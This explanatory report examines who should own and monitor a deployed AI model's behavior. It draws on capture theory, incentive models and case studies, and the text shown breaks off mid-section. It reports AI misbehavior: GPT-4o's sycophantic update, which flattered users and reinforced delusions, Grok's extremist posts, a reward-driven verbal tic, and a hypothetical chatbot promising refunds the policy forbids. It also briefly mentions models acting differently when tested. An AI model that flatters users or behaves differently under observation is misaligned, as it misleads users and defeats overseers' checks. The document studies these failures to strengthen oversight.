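# Who inside an organization should own the ongoing behavior of a deployed model

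## What does it mean to own the behavior of a deployed model?

A deployed model is an AI model in real use, together with the prompts, settings and software that shape what it does. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, and hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse. Owning a deployed model's behavior means being responsible after launch for noticing when it goes wrong, deciding what to do, and making sure someone does it. Some organizations leave this work to the team that runs the product, some set up a separate unit, some rely on the company that supplied the model, and some let outsiders examine it. The choice matters most when someone has to report a problem, because the people who earn money from a model would often rather not hear about it.

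In a hypothetical example, a kitchen-appliance retailer puts a customer-service assistant on its website in March. An outside company supplies the language model. The retailer's web team wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and linked the model to the returns policy. Before launch, the team tested the assistant on 400 sample questions, and it answered 388 correctly. In June, customers start bringing opened blenders to the shops, along with printouts of the assistant's replies offering a full refund, which the policy does not allow. The web team points to its test results. The supplier's support desk replies that the model meets its specification. The legal department never saw the assistant, the finance department knows only that refunds are up, and the manager who approved the launch moved to another job in April.

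Real organizations have the same trouble. In spring 2025, the US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after launch, with more than 250 participants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports that participants were still asking "Who should do monitoring?" and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The paper considers a system deployed once it is in at least partial working operation, so a trial with a tenth of the retailer's customers would count. Monitoring is any kind of measurement from then on. Ongoing monitoring, which the retailer needed, means checking repeatedly that a model still does its intended job. The 400 questions were a validation, a test of whether a model is sound and fit for its use, and nobody had planned to repeat it.

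### Developer and deployer

The supplier in this case is the developer, or vendor, which builds a model and supplies it to others. The retailer is the deployer, which puts the model to use. EU law makes nearly the same distinction. Under the AI Act's definitions, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The retailer would probably count as both because, although it used somebody else's model, it built the assistant and put its own name on it.

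The developer and the deployer each see only part of what is going on. A developer does not know how people use its model unless the deployer monitors that use and reports back. Rao and colleagues take this problem from a 2024 index of developers' transparency. Workshop participants named rapid vendor releases as an obstacle, because new features need checking before anyone switches them on.

An AI company that sells a chatbot based on its own model is both developer and deployer. Its departments divide the work without a contract, so the boundary between the two roles is easier to blur.

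### Why behavior changes when nobody retrains the model

Nobody at the retailer retrained anything between March and June. That is less of a defense than it sounds.

One reason is drift, which is when a model's performance changes because the world, the users or the inputs have changed. By June the shops were selling ice-cream makers, and the launch test contained hardly any questions about them. Medicine has better-documented examples. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of hospital AI after the development stage. These studies traced changes in performance to the mix of patients, a changed laboratory test or the make of a scanner. In one of them, by Kore and colleagues, the incoming data drifted in clinically meaningful ways while the overall performance figures showed no obvious decline. An average can hide a fault that affects one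 group of patients, or one kind of refund. People also find new uses for a tool. The web team tested an assistant for deliveries and returns, and by May customers were asking it to settle warranty disputes.

Anyone with access to a deployed model's prompt can also change its behavior, with an edit that takes a minute. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make the answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the code, and the company removed it four days later. That edit was one of three product changes behind six weeks of complaints, including a lower default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, had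 not changed. At first, neither the staff's own use nor their tests reproduced the problems, and Anthropic had difficulty telling the complaints apart from normal user feedback.

Code around the model can cause worse failures. On July 7, 2025, an update upstream of xAI's chatbot Grok caused it to "deviate from its intended behavior", according to the team's apology quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and Grok posted replies with Nazi references. The company said the update was "independent of the underlying language model" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*). Anthropic and xAI each controlled both the model and the product, so they could look up every change, which a deployer that buys its model usually cannot do.

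Connecting a model to new tools matters for the same reason. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) agree to revise their report on a model's risks when events undermine it. The Code's examples include the model gaining access to more tools and a material change in how people use it.

Three changes affected the retailer's assistant in May. The web team trimmed the system prompt to make answers shorter and lost a sentence about opened goods. The marketing department added a page about one brand's sixty-day guarantee to the documents that the assistant searches. The developer moved its customers to a newer version of the model. Any one of these changes might have been harmless alone. Working out what happened takes two weeks because a different group holds the record of each change.

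### The jobs inside ownership

Owning the assistant involves six jobs. At the retailer, these have ended up with different people, mostly by accident.

| Job | What it involves | Who has it at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Deciding what counts as a right answer, and how many wrong ones are too many | The head of customer service |
| Watching | Checking answers against the standard, week after week | An analyst on the web team |
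| Investigating | Finding out why the answers went wrong | An engineer, with help from the developer |
| Deciding | Choosing whether to carry on, restrict the assistant or switch it off | The sales director |
| Fixing | Changing the prompt, the documents or the model | The web team, marketing or the developer |
| Telling those affected | Informing customers who received wrong answers, and the staff who deal with them | Nobody, so far |

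The head of customer service wrote the returns policy but never said how many errors were acceptable, so the analyst has nothing to compare her figures with. She tracks response times and customer ratings, which the software collects automatically. Checking whether an answer was correct takes a person, or at least a reliable set of reference answers, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of such answers as one of the barriers to monitoring. Ratings are a poor substitute because a customer who has just been wrongly promised a full refund gives five stars, so wrong answers can raise the satisfaction score.

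Investigating should be listed separately because poor performance figures can be misleading. El Arab and colleagues describe work by Kim and colleagues on hospital models whose successes look like failures. When staff act on a warning and prevent the predicted harm, the warning appears to have been a mistake. Retraining a model on that evidence could damage it.

Now suppose the analyst monitors the assistant well. In early June she reads a sample of conversations and finds that 9 in every 100 refund answers are wrong. She reports this to the sales director, who asks for two more weeks of data because the summer sale is about to start. The assistant handles 2,000 refund conversations a week, so the delay means another 360 wrong answers. The analyst found the problem but couldn't act on it because she lacked stop authority, the power to restrict, roll back or switch off a model without the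 consent of those who profit from it. She could use that authority narrowly, by sending refund questions to human staff while the assistant continues to track parcels.

The EU's AI Act has a related requirement for those who deploy high-risk systems, though a refund assistant would hardly count as one. They must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* puts it. Hospital research also suggests that authority matters. Across their 18 studies, El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was easier to act on when it was connected to a way of correcting the problem, with clear ownership and a route for escalation. In one hospital service, staff responded to failures by changing the rules that sent images to the model, and by replacing a model. This evidence is thin, because few of the studies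 followed models in live use, many came from radiology, and almost no trials compare oversight arrangements. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, an earlier review of 25 other reviews by the same group (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), found that the literature consistently recommended monitoring but was much less settled on when a signal should trigger action and what the action should be.

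### Answering, doing and checking

Accountability means answering for a model, responsibility in the narrow sense means doing the work, and assurance means checking independently that others have done it. The analyst and the engineer are responsible for their parts. The manager who approved the launch was accountable, but when that manager changed jobs in April, the work continued and nobody took over the accountability. A model owner is the named person or unit that answers for a model's use and performance. US bank supervisors included this role in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, describing it as "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" (text from the FDIC, 2024). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has since superseded SR 11-7. The retailer also has no independent checking. Someone with no stake in the assistant would need to pull fifty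 conversations at random and find out whether the analyst's weekly check really took place.

Internal auditors' standard way of arranging these roles is called the three lines model. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, published the current version in a position paper, IIA (2020), and updated it in 2024. The first line is operations, the people who supply the product and manage its risks. The second line is risk control, whose specialists advise, monitor and challenge operations. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, and internal audit stays out of management's decisions so that it can judge them. At the retailer, the web team and customer service would be the first line. A compliance officer would have been the second, but nobody consulted one.

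The separation between operations and risk control is weaker than the diagram suggests. Risk-control staff help shape management's decisions, so the IIA regards them as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. The first and second lines describe roles, and one person may hold both. Even with a risk-control team in place, the people who run the product still have to manage its risks.

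Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposed the arrangement for AI companies, which at the time did not seem to have adopted it. The Code of Practice on artificialintelligenceact.eu now calls for much the same division among its signatories, with separate responsibilities for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Schuett also reports objections to the arrangement, including that layers of oversight can leave everyone assuming somebody else is looking, and that risk-control staff may see only what operations staff choose to show them. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three-quarters of those who knew the arrangement said their organization followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Its failure to prevent past scandals is only weak evidence against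 it, because the companies may have applied it badly.

### Four places to put the work

Roles need people to fill them, and organizations find those people in four main ways, often using more than one at a time.

An embedded team watches a model's behavior and reports to the product or business line that runs it. Its big advantage is being close enough to the work that the people who edited a prompt can connect the edit to the next day's complaints and quickly undo it. Practitioners who manage non-financial risks made a similar point to FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets. They said ownership worked best with the decision-makers closest to the source of a risk, supported by expert challenge from the second line, and that problems could persist where several teams shared the work and nobody answered for the whole.

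An independent internal unit monitors the deployed model from outside the product line. Its staff can report that the refund assistant is failing without putting their own sales targets at risk. This gives some protection against capture, where an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. Because the staff still work inside the organization, they can read its records and question its engineers.

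When a contract or law places duties on the vendor, the developer takes on part of the work. If the new version of the model caused the refund errors, hundreds of other shops may have the same fault, and only the developer can see all of them and repair the model. The EU's AI Act builds on this idea with a "post-market monitoring system", which artificialintelligenceact.eu defines as providers collecting and reviewing experience from the use of their systems to spot any need for immediate correction.

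A third-party monitor is an outside body that examines a deployed model or the company running it. The sales director cannot reassign the monitor's staff or delay their promotion. The monitor can also compare companies and, if its terms allow, report its findings to a regulator or the public, including the customers with the blenders.

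## Why might the people responsible for a model fail to act on what they see?

The sales director responded to the analyst's report by asking for more data, as sensible managers often do, and the wrong answers continued, though nobody at the retailer had lied. Economists and lawyers have studied failures like this for more than fifty years, mostly in government agencies, and call them capture.

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* argued in 1971 that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business and had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* notes that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in Stigler's article. An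 anniversary essay in ProMarket considers the article's most famous sentence an overclaim, though Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

Later scholars tightened the definition. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) uses one that requires intent, in which the industry itself must repeatedly push regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The sales director had no such plan. The looser definition, which doesn't require bad faith, is more useful inside a company because the customers with the blenders lose the same money whether or not anyone intended it.

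A looser definition also makes capture harder to prove. Kwak says that bad outcomes before the 2008 crisis don't prove that bank regulators made bad decisions, and that reasonable people could have disagreed about many of their choices. When one regulator sided with Citibank in a lawsuit over credit-card late fees, it could argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. Asking for two more weeks of data is sometimes right too. Kwak cites a test from Levine and Forrence, which is whether an informed public would have supported the choice. At the retailer, the test is whether the board would have agreed to the delay if it had seen the analyst's figures.

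### How overseers come to side with the overseen

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely when technology changes fast, the industry knows much more than its regulator, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The paper is about governments and AI companies, but the first two conditions also apply to a product team and the colleague who checks its work.

Worry about pay and careers is an obvious reason not to act. The analyst's manager on the web team writes her annual review, and her next job in the company probably depends on people whose product she has been criticizing. Regulators outside the company face similar incentives. Kwak counts 148 former employees of US financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private regulators for AI, notes that the people qualified to work in an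 industry are often the ones qualified to regulate it, which can lead to group-think about the risks.

Overseers can also depend on the people they oversee for information. US agencies have to consider everything that interested parties submit, and Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar whom Kwak cites, describes how interest groups exploit this by flooding regulators with complex material. A safety reviewer who receives a 90-page test report on the afternoon before a launch is in much the same position, even if the report is honest.

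Kwak focuses on shared outlook, or "cultural capture". People tend to adopt the views of those they regard as their own group, those they look up to, and those they know socially. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that grouped people arbitrarily. Trainee officers in the Swiss army, assigned to platoons at random, trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. In another experiment, people offered more money to players whom the experimenters had labeled "stars", supposedly for their quiz scores but in effect at random. Kwak also reports that when staff of the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, a company executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

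Results from laboratory games may not carry over to decisions about mortgages, and Kwak concedes that nobody can prove cultural capture in most real cases, because a belief always has other possible causes. Culture can also protect against capture. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency often join because they care about the environment, which Kwak suggests helps them resist the industries they regulate. The people a safety unit recruits may therefore matter as much as its place on the organization chart.

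Those being overseen can also weaken oversight quietly if they control its funding. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a pre-crisis bank regulator, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and in Kwak's account it seems to have courted them by promising lax regulation. Within a company, a budget holder who dislikes the monitoring can leave a vacancy open or decline to pay people to grade the model's answers, without openly opposing it. The weekly report will still arrive, but it will be based on fewer conversations each time.

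The last resort is to abolish the unit or give it a different job. The US government did something like this when it turned its AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) cites the change as a sign that a government's goals may not stay aligned with safety goals. The center survived, but with a new remit after a change of administration. The episode therefore shows how vulnerable an overseer is, but not that any company captured it. Staff who expect such a change may start choosing carefully which findings to report well before it happens.

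### Paying for launches

The way managers are paid can be enough to keep them from acting on what they see, even if none of them wants an unsafe product. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows this with a model of a worker who has several tasks. Its opening example is schoolteachers. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may work harder on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which are not scored. The paper mentions a South Carolina teacher who went further in 1989 and gave her class the answers. The equivalent at the retailer would be to tune the assistant to the 400 launch questions.

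Suppose a product team divides its time between launching features, which the company can count, and looking for faults, which it can't. In the simplest version of the model, the best bonus rate for the task the company can count is

(B₁ − d × B₂) ÷ (1 + risk term).

B₁ is the value to the company of one more hour spent on launches, B₂ is the value of one more hour spent looking for faults, and d is the number of fault-finding hours that each extra launch hour displaces. The risk term grows with the noise in the measurement and with the workers' dislike of uncertain pay. If a launch hour is worth 10, a fault-finding hour is worth 8, and each launch hour displaces half an hour of fault-finding, the top of the fraction is 10 − 4 = 6. If each launch hour displaces nine-tenths of an hour instead, the top falls to 2.8. If a fault-finding hour is also worth 12 rather than 8, the top falls to −0.8,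 and the company would do better to charge the team for launching than to reward it.

In the extreme case, hours are fully interchangeable between the two tasks and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then draws all the effort to it, so the best contract is a flat wage. A flat wage works only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, up to that limit, don't mind how their employer divides it. They also see rigid rules as a sensible substitute for incentives where performance is hard to measure. An example would be a rule that nobody ships a new prompt until someone has read last week's sample.

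Their advice on designing jobs is to make one person responsible for each task, because sharing responsibility exposes two people to the risk of a bad result without getting more effort from them. They also advise giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers, with stronger incentives for the easily measured ones. This supports having a separate person monitor the model, on a fixed salary.

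Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge several limits to this support. Their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to rearrange tasks, and quality cannot always be separated from output. An engineer who shortens a prompt also affects its safety, so the company can assign monitoring to somebody else, but the engineer must still take some care. Their evidence also comes from other settings, such as electronics firms that tend to employ their own sales staff, rather than outside agents, when individual sales are hard to measure.

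### When the lead gains and the company loses

A product lead deciding whether to keep a faulty model live for another quarter may gain from doing so even if the company loses. In an invented example, with amounts in thousands of dollars, keeping the model live earns the company 150 but carries an expected loss of 200 from refunds, lawsuits and departing customers, which leaves the company 50 worse off. The lead collects a bonus of 100 for hitting the quarter's target and bears a tenth of the expected loss, or 20, through a lower share price and some damage to reputation, for a net gain of 80.

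If the company changed only the lead's share of the losses, that share would have to exceed half to reverse the lead's preference. Few employment contracts come near that. Cutting the bonus below 20 would also work, but most sales departments would fiercely resist it.

So the company appoints a monitor. Jean Tirole, a French economist, modeled what can happen next in 1986, with an owner, a supervisor and a worker whom the supervisor watches. The supervisor may find evidence that the owner would want, and the worker may make it worth the supervisor's while to hide it. In a much simplified form, the monitor reports the fault if

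r + pF ≥ kG.

The left side is the monitor's expected gain from speaking up, including the penalty it avoids, and the right side is the value of staying silent.

| Term | Meaning | Value | What the organization can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | The lead's gain from silence | 80 | The size of launch bonuses, and the lead's share of losses |
| k | The share of that gain that can reach the monitor as favors or goodwill | 0.5 | Who hires, reviews and promotes the monitor |
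| r | The monitor's reward for reporting | 10 | Pay, promotion and protection from retaliation |
| p | The chance that silence is discovered | 0.1 | Random rechecks, complaint records and outside access |
| F | The penalty if it is | 200 | Contract terms and professional sanctions |

The lead offers favors rather than cash, such as a kind word at promotion time or an invitation to join the next big project. Some of their value is lost in the transfer, which is why k is below 1. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) argues that such losses vary with the size of the stakes, so a fixed k is a simplification.

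With these values, speaking is worth 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 30 and silence is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40, so the monitor keeps quiet. If the monitor's reviews and promotions move to another department and k halves to 0.25, silence is worth only 20 and the monitor reports. Doubling p to 0.2 also works, because speaking is then worth 50. Doubling the lead's share of the losses to a fifth cuts G to 60, so speaking and silence are both worth 30. That is enough for the monitor to report, although the lead would still much rather keep the model live.

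In many workplaces r is negative, because colleagues resent the person who hurt the quarter's results and any thanks come later. If r is −10, speaking up is worth 10, so halving k or doubling p is no longer enough on its own, and both are needed.

Punishing a monitor for staying silent requires proof that the monitor knew about the problem, which limits what a heavier penalty can do. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover a supervisor who accepts a favor in return for not looking at all. An analyst who stops sampling refund conversations, for example, has no findings to conceal. In the paper's model, an owner can sometimes ignore this danger when supervision is inexpensive and readily produces information. Checking whether a chatbot misquoted a returns policy may meet those conditions. Finding out whether a model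 behaves differently when it is being tested is slower and more expensive, and an overseer could put it off for months without anyone noticing.

The inequality also covers only whether the monitor reports a problem, not what happens afterward. The retailer's analyst did report the problem, but to the person whose sales depended on the assistant. If a report goes only to the lead, it reaches someone who is 80 better off ignoring it.

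### The case against distance

The arithmetic so far favors moving the monitor away from the product, but a distant monitor may not understand what it sees. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who understands a proposal can choose what she prefers, but one who doesn't will usually approve what her subordinate puts forward for fear of picking something worse, which gives the subordinate the real authority.

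The product team effectively decides when it understands a proposal and the overseer does not. The probability of this is (1 − E) × e, where E is the chance that the overseer understands the proposal and e is the chance that the team does. If a safety unit understands one proposal in five and the team understands nine in ten, the team decides 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If the unit oversees twice as many products and so understands only one proposal in ten, the figure rises to 81 percent, even though the unit has the same formal right of veto. Urgency also increases the team's control, since Aghion and Tirole find that a superior investigates less when a product will soon be obsolete, and AI products age quickly.

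A veto can reduce what the overseer learns. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a team briefs its superior only if it expects to benefit enough from the decision she would make once well informed. If her choice would give the team, on average, 30 percent of what it gets from its own favorite, and the team has a 90 percent chance of identifying that favorite unaided, it does better by saying nothing. When the team holds the right to decide, it always benefits from a better-informed superior and so has no reason to withhold information, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would always be true in a more realistic model.

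They offer a partial solution in a footnote. If one of the options would do real harm, an overseer who knows nothing can refuse to approve anything until the team produces evidence that rules that option out. She must be able to verify the evidence, so she would need something like a log of every refund conversation rather than the team's assurance that testing went well. They also describe an arrangement in which a subordinate goes ahead without permission, and the superior reviews the result afterwards and stops it, at some cost, only when the loss is large. This is much like how a safety unit might use stop authority after launch.

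One paper models the choice among new projects when nobody knows at the outset which is best. In that setting, subordinates show less initiative when a superior interferes more. The paper contrasts this with catching tax cheats, where both sides know what counts as cheating and more inspection simply improves behavior. Wrong answers about refunds resemble tax cheating because the refund policy is written down. A new kind of failure is closer to the choice among projects, and the overseer needs the team to be curious as well as obedient to deal with it.

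To some extent, an organization can give a monitor both independence and close knowledge of the model. The monitor can sit beside the engineers and have full access to their logs, but report to a boss in another building. Kwak's evidence suggests that sitting with the engineers still weakens independence, because someone who spends every day with them will come to share their sense of which faults matter. Rotating staff would limit that, but each rotation loses some of what the last person learned.

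### What the models leave out

All three models assume that people calculate their own advantage, but few analysts work out kG before deciding whether to report a fault. Some report one because they would be ashamed not to. Kwak also notes that general interests sometimes win against special ones, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone. An economist could count shame as part of r, but if r can include any motive, the inequality can be made to fit whatever people did and can't predict what they will do.

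The more practical gap is that raising F does not affect a monitor who sincerely believes the errors are trivial, having picked up that view in informal conversation. Kwak warns that a system designed only to counter self-interest protects regulators from bribery but not from other influences. Some scholars of regulatory capture recommend countering those influences with a standing devil's advocate or experts from varied backgrounds.

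Researchers also have little direct evidence on how independence trades off against knowledge inside companies. Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate, but this count misses the proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. A safety unit that has blocked nothing in two years may be powerless, or it may be so powerful that nobody brings it a bad launch. The direction of the effects is more credible than any estimate of their size, though bank records and a field experiment on auditors offer firmer evidence on particular points.

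### Five tests for any overseer

Five questions follow from the routes to capture and the terms in the models. They apply equally to an embedded analyst, a hospital committee and an outside auditor.

| Test | What a bad answer allows | The retailer's analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseer? | Favors, retaliation and abolition | The head of the web team |
| Who funds it? | Starvation by budget | The web team |
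| What can it see? | Approval without understanding | Conversations, but not every record of changes |
| What can it stop? | Delay after a clear warning | Nothing |
| Whom can it tell? | Burial of the report | The sales director |

Appointment comes first because it affects both k and r. Whoever controls the monitor's career decides how much goodwill the monitor can receive and how much speaking up will hurt. Removal needs separate consideration because even a unit with a distinguished head can be closed quickly if nothing protects it.

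Funding is a separate test because job security is of little use to an overseer who lacks the means to do the job. An overseer with too few people understands fewer proposals, so E falls and real authority shifts back to the product team. The overseer's access to information also affects E and the chance of finding a fault. Raw logs are more useful than summaries written by the product team.

The power to stop a model matters because the lead gains 80 from delay. If the lead also makes the decision, even a perfect report may change nothing. The last test affects p, because a manager will find it harder to sit on a finding if the overseer can go to the board, a regulator or the public. If a second body receives the same data, the overseer's own silence is also easier to discover.

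An overseer with strong answers to all five questions may misuse its power. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a powerful regulator of AI laboratories could use safety reporting as a cover for surveillance, or retaliate against companies that fall out of political favor. An internal unit has smaller temptations, but it can still block a rival's project or delay a useful fix to show its importance. The five questions therefore also apply to whoever checks the overseer.

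## What happens when the team that builds the product also answers for its behavior?

The retailer's analyst does badly on all five tests, but she sits a few desks from the engineer who can fix the assistant. That closeness is the main argument for an embedded team, which sees the logs first and can release a correction the same day. At the retailer, each day saved would have kept about 26 customers from getting a wrong answer about refunds.

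### The case for keeping the work close

OpenAI has published a good example of what a team close to its product can achieve. Its models had begun putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar and the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent.

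This did not look especially alarming, and the cause stayed unknown until after GPT-5.4 came out a few months later, when staff and users noticed many more goblins. Investigators then checked where the goblins appeared. Nerdy, one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The investigators also compared the model's answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. One reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to raise) was meant to encourage a nerdy style, and it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. The habit had also spread to conversations in which nobody had chosen Nerdy.

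An outside monitor could have counted the mentions of goblins, but finding the cause required the training outputs, the reward scores, a record of which personality each user had picked, and somebody who suspected a connection. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, so employees testing it in Codex, the company's programming tool, saw goblins in its outputs again and added an instruction to suppress them.

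The company still took months to find the cause after the first clear evidence. The goblins were harmless, and waiting was probably reasonable, but people who have got used to a fault may also decide to wait when the fault is worse.

OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Agent Post-Training, Personality* describes staff who own projects "end to end", from noticing a subtle behavioral failure through training and evaluation to launch. The same person would notice, investigate and fix a problem, which would avoid the two weeks the retailer spent matching one department's records with another's. But that person would also be working toward a launch. The advertisement asks recruits to study which behaviors create trust, satisfaction and "continued use", and continued use helps revenue even when it doesn't benefit the user.

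### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the update had made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two post-mortems. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin", and a commentary titled *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called it "paper thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), appeared on May 2 and is far more detailed.

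To update a model, OpenAI's staff train it on examples of ideal responses, then score its answers with several reward signals. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behavior (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The added signal probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor the more agreeable answer.

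The update then went through the usual checks. In offline evaluations, staff ran the model on prepared questions, and the results looked generally good. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of that process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

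OpenAI also has experienced staff spend time talking to each new model, which they call a "vibe check". Some of these testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. People at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the testers didn't name it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had good numbers but also the testers' vague unease, and it launched because of the users' reactions. In the post-mortem, OpenAI writes that "we" made this decision, without naming a person or an office.

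The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they were sure the model was misbehaving. Late that night they edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults.

Few outside overseers could have acted that quickly. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a five-day fault could reach many people. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points to press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced and argues that the update made an existing problem much worse, though the evidence for this was anecdotal. Similar stories continued to appear, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) discussed the episode that July, after a newspaper article about users whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

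### Which job failed

OpenAI's staff monitored and fixed the model well once it was live. The failures came earlier, in setting the standard and deciding whether to launch. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had turned that principle into a launch test with a pass mark. The company had also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it, a flaw the retailer's satisfaction score shares.

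OpenAI also communicated the update poorly. It expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and its release notes left out much of what had changed.

The reporting line may not explain all this, because an independent unit with the same good test results and the same vague doubts from testers might also have launched the update. Overruling the testers was sensible if they had felt just as uneasy about GPT-4o's other major updates and those had turned out fine, but reckless if they had never raised such doubts before. The post-mortem includes no record of the testers' doubts about earlier updates or how those updates turned out, and a company that wants to rely on its testers' judgment would need to keep one.

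Independence might have helped by shifting the burden of proof. The testers needed a strong reason to delay the launch, while the people who wanted to launch could point to the numbers. Someone with the power to withhold approval until the team had ruled out serious harm, as Aghion and Tirole suggest, could have asked what "off" meant and requested a test for it. Even a small test of whether the model agreed with bad ideas might have settled the argument.

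OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It promised to approve model behavior explicitly before each launch, and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block one. It also promised to act on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

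These rules widen the reasons for stopping a launch but don't specify who must approve it. If the people who want the launch also decide whether a tester's doubt is serious enough to stop it, the testers are only a little better off. A company will also find it easier to heed its testers in the month after a public embarrassment than in the week before a rival's release.

### Moving the behavior team closer

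The researchers on OpenAI's Model Behavior team worked on its models' personality and on reducing sycophancy. In September 2025, the press reported that the company was moving the team into its post-training group, which does the kind of training that had gone wrong in April. The chief research officer said the move was meant to bring the team's work closer to core model development. Joanne Jang, who had led the team, moved to a new project inside the company.

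There is a good reason for the team that builds a model to also answer for its behavior. The sycophancy came from the way reward signals combined, and someone who helps choose those signals can object before the model exists. A separate team would first see the finished model a few days before launch and could offer little more than an intuition about it. But people who judge a model's behavior find it harder to call it a failure when their own boss is responsible for the training.

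No good evidence yet shows which effect is larger. OpenAI investigated the goblins after the move, but it credits the "research team" in general, so we can learn little from the episode about the new reporting line. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reported that by July 2026 both Jang and Max Schwarzer, the head of post-training when the team joined it, had left the company. Another undated advertisement, OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, still lists a Personality & Model Behavior team under post-training and says that the team integrates its research into ChatGPT. Neither this advertisement nor the one for agent personality mentions any power to hold back a launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that the company's separate safety teams have since moved into research too, and now report to a vice president of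 research and safety.

### Who may change a live model

A team that can repair a model in an evening can break it just as quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain three bad changes to its chatbot Grok in 2025.

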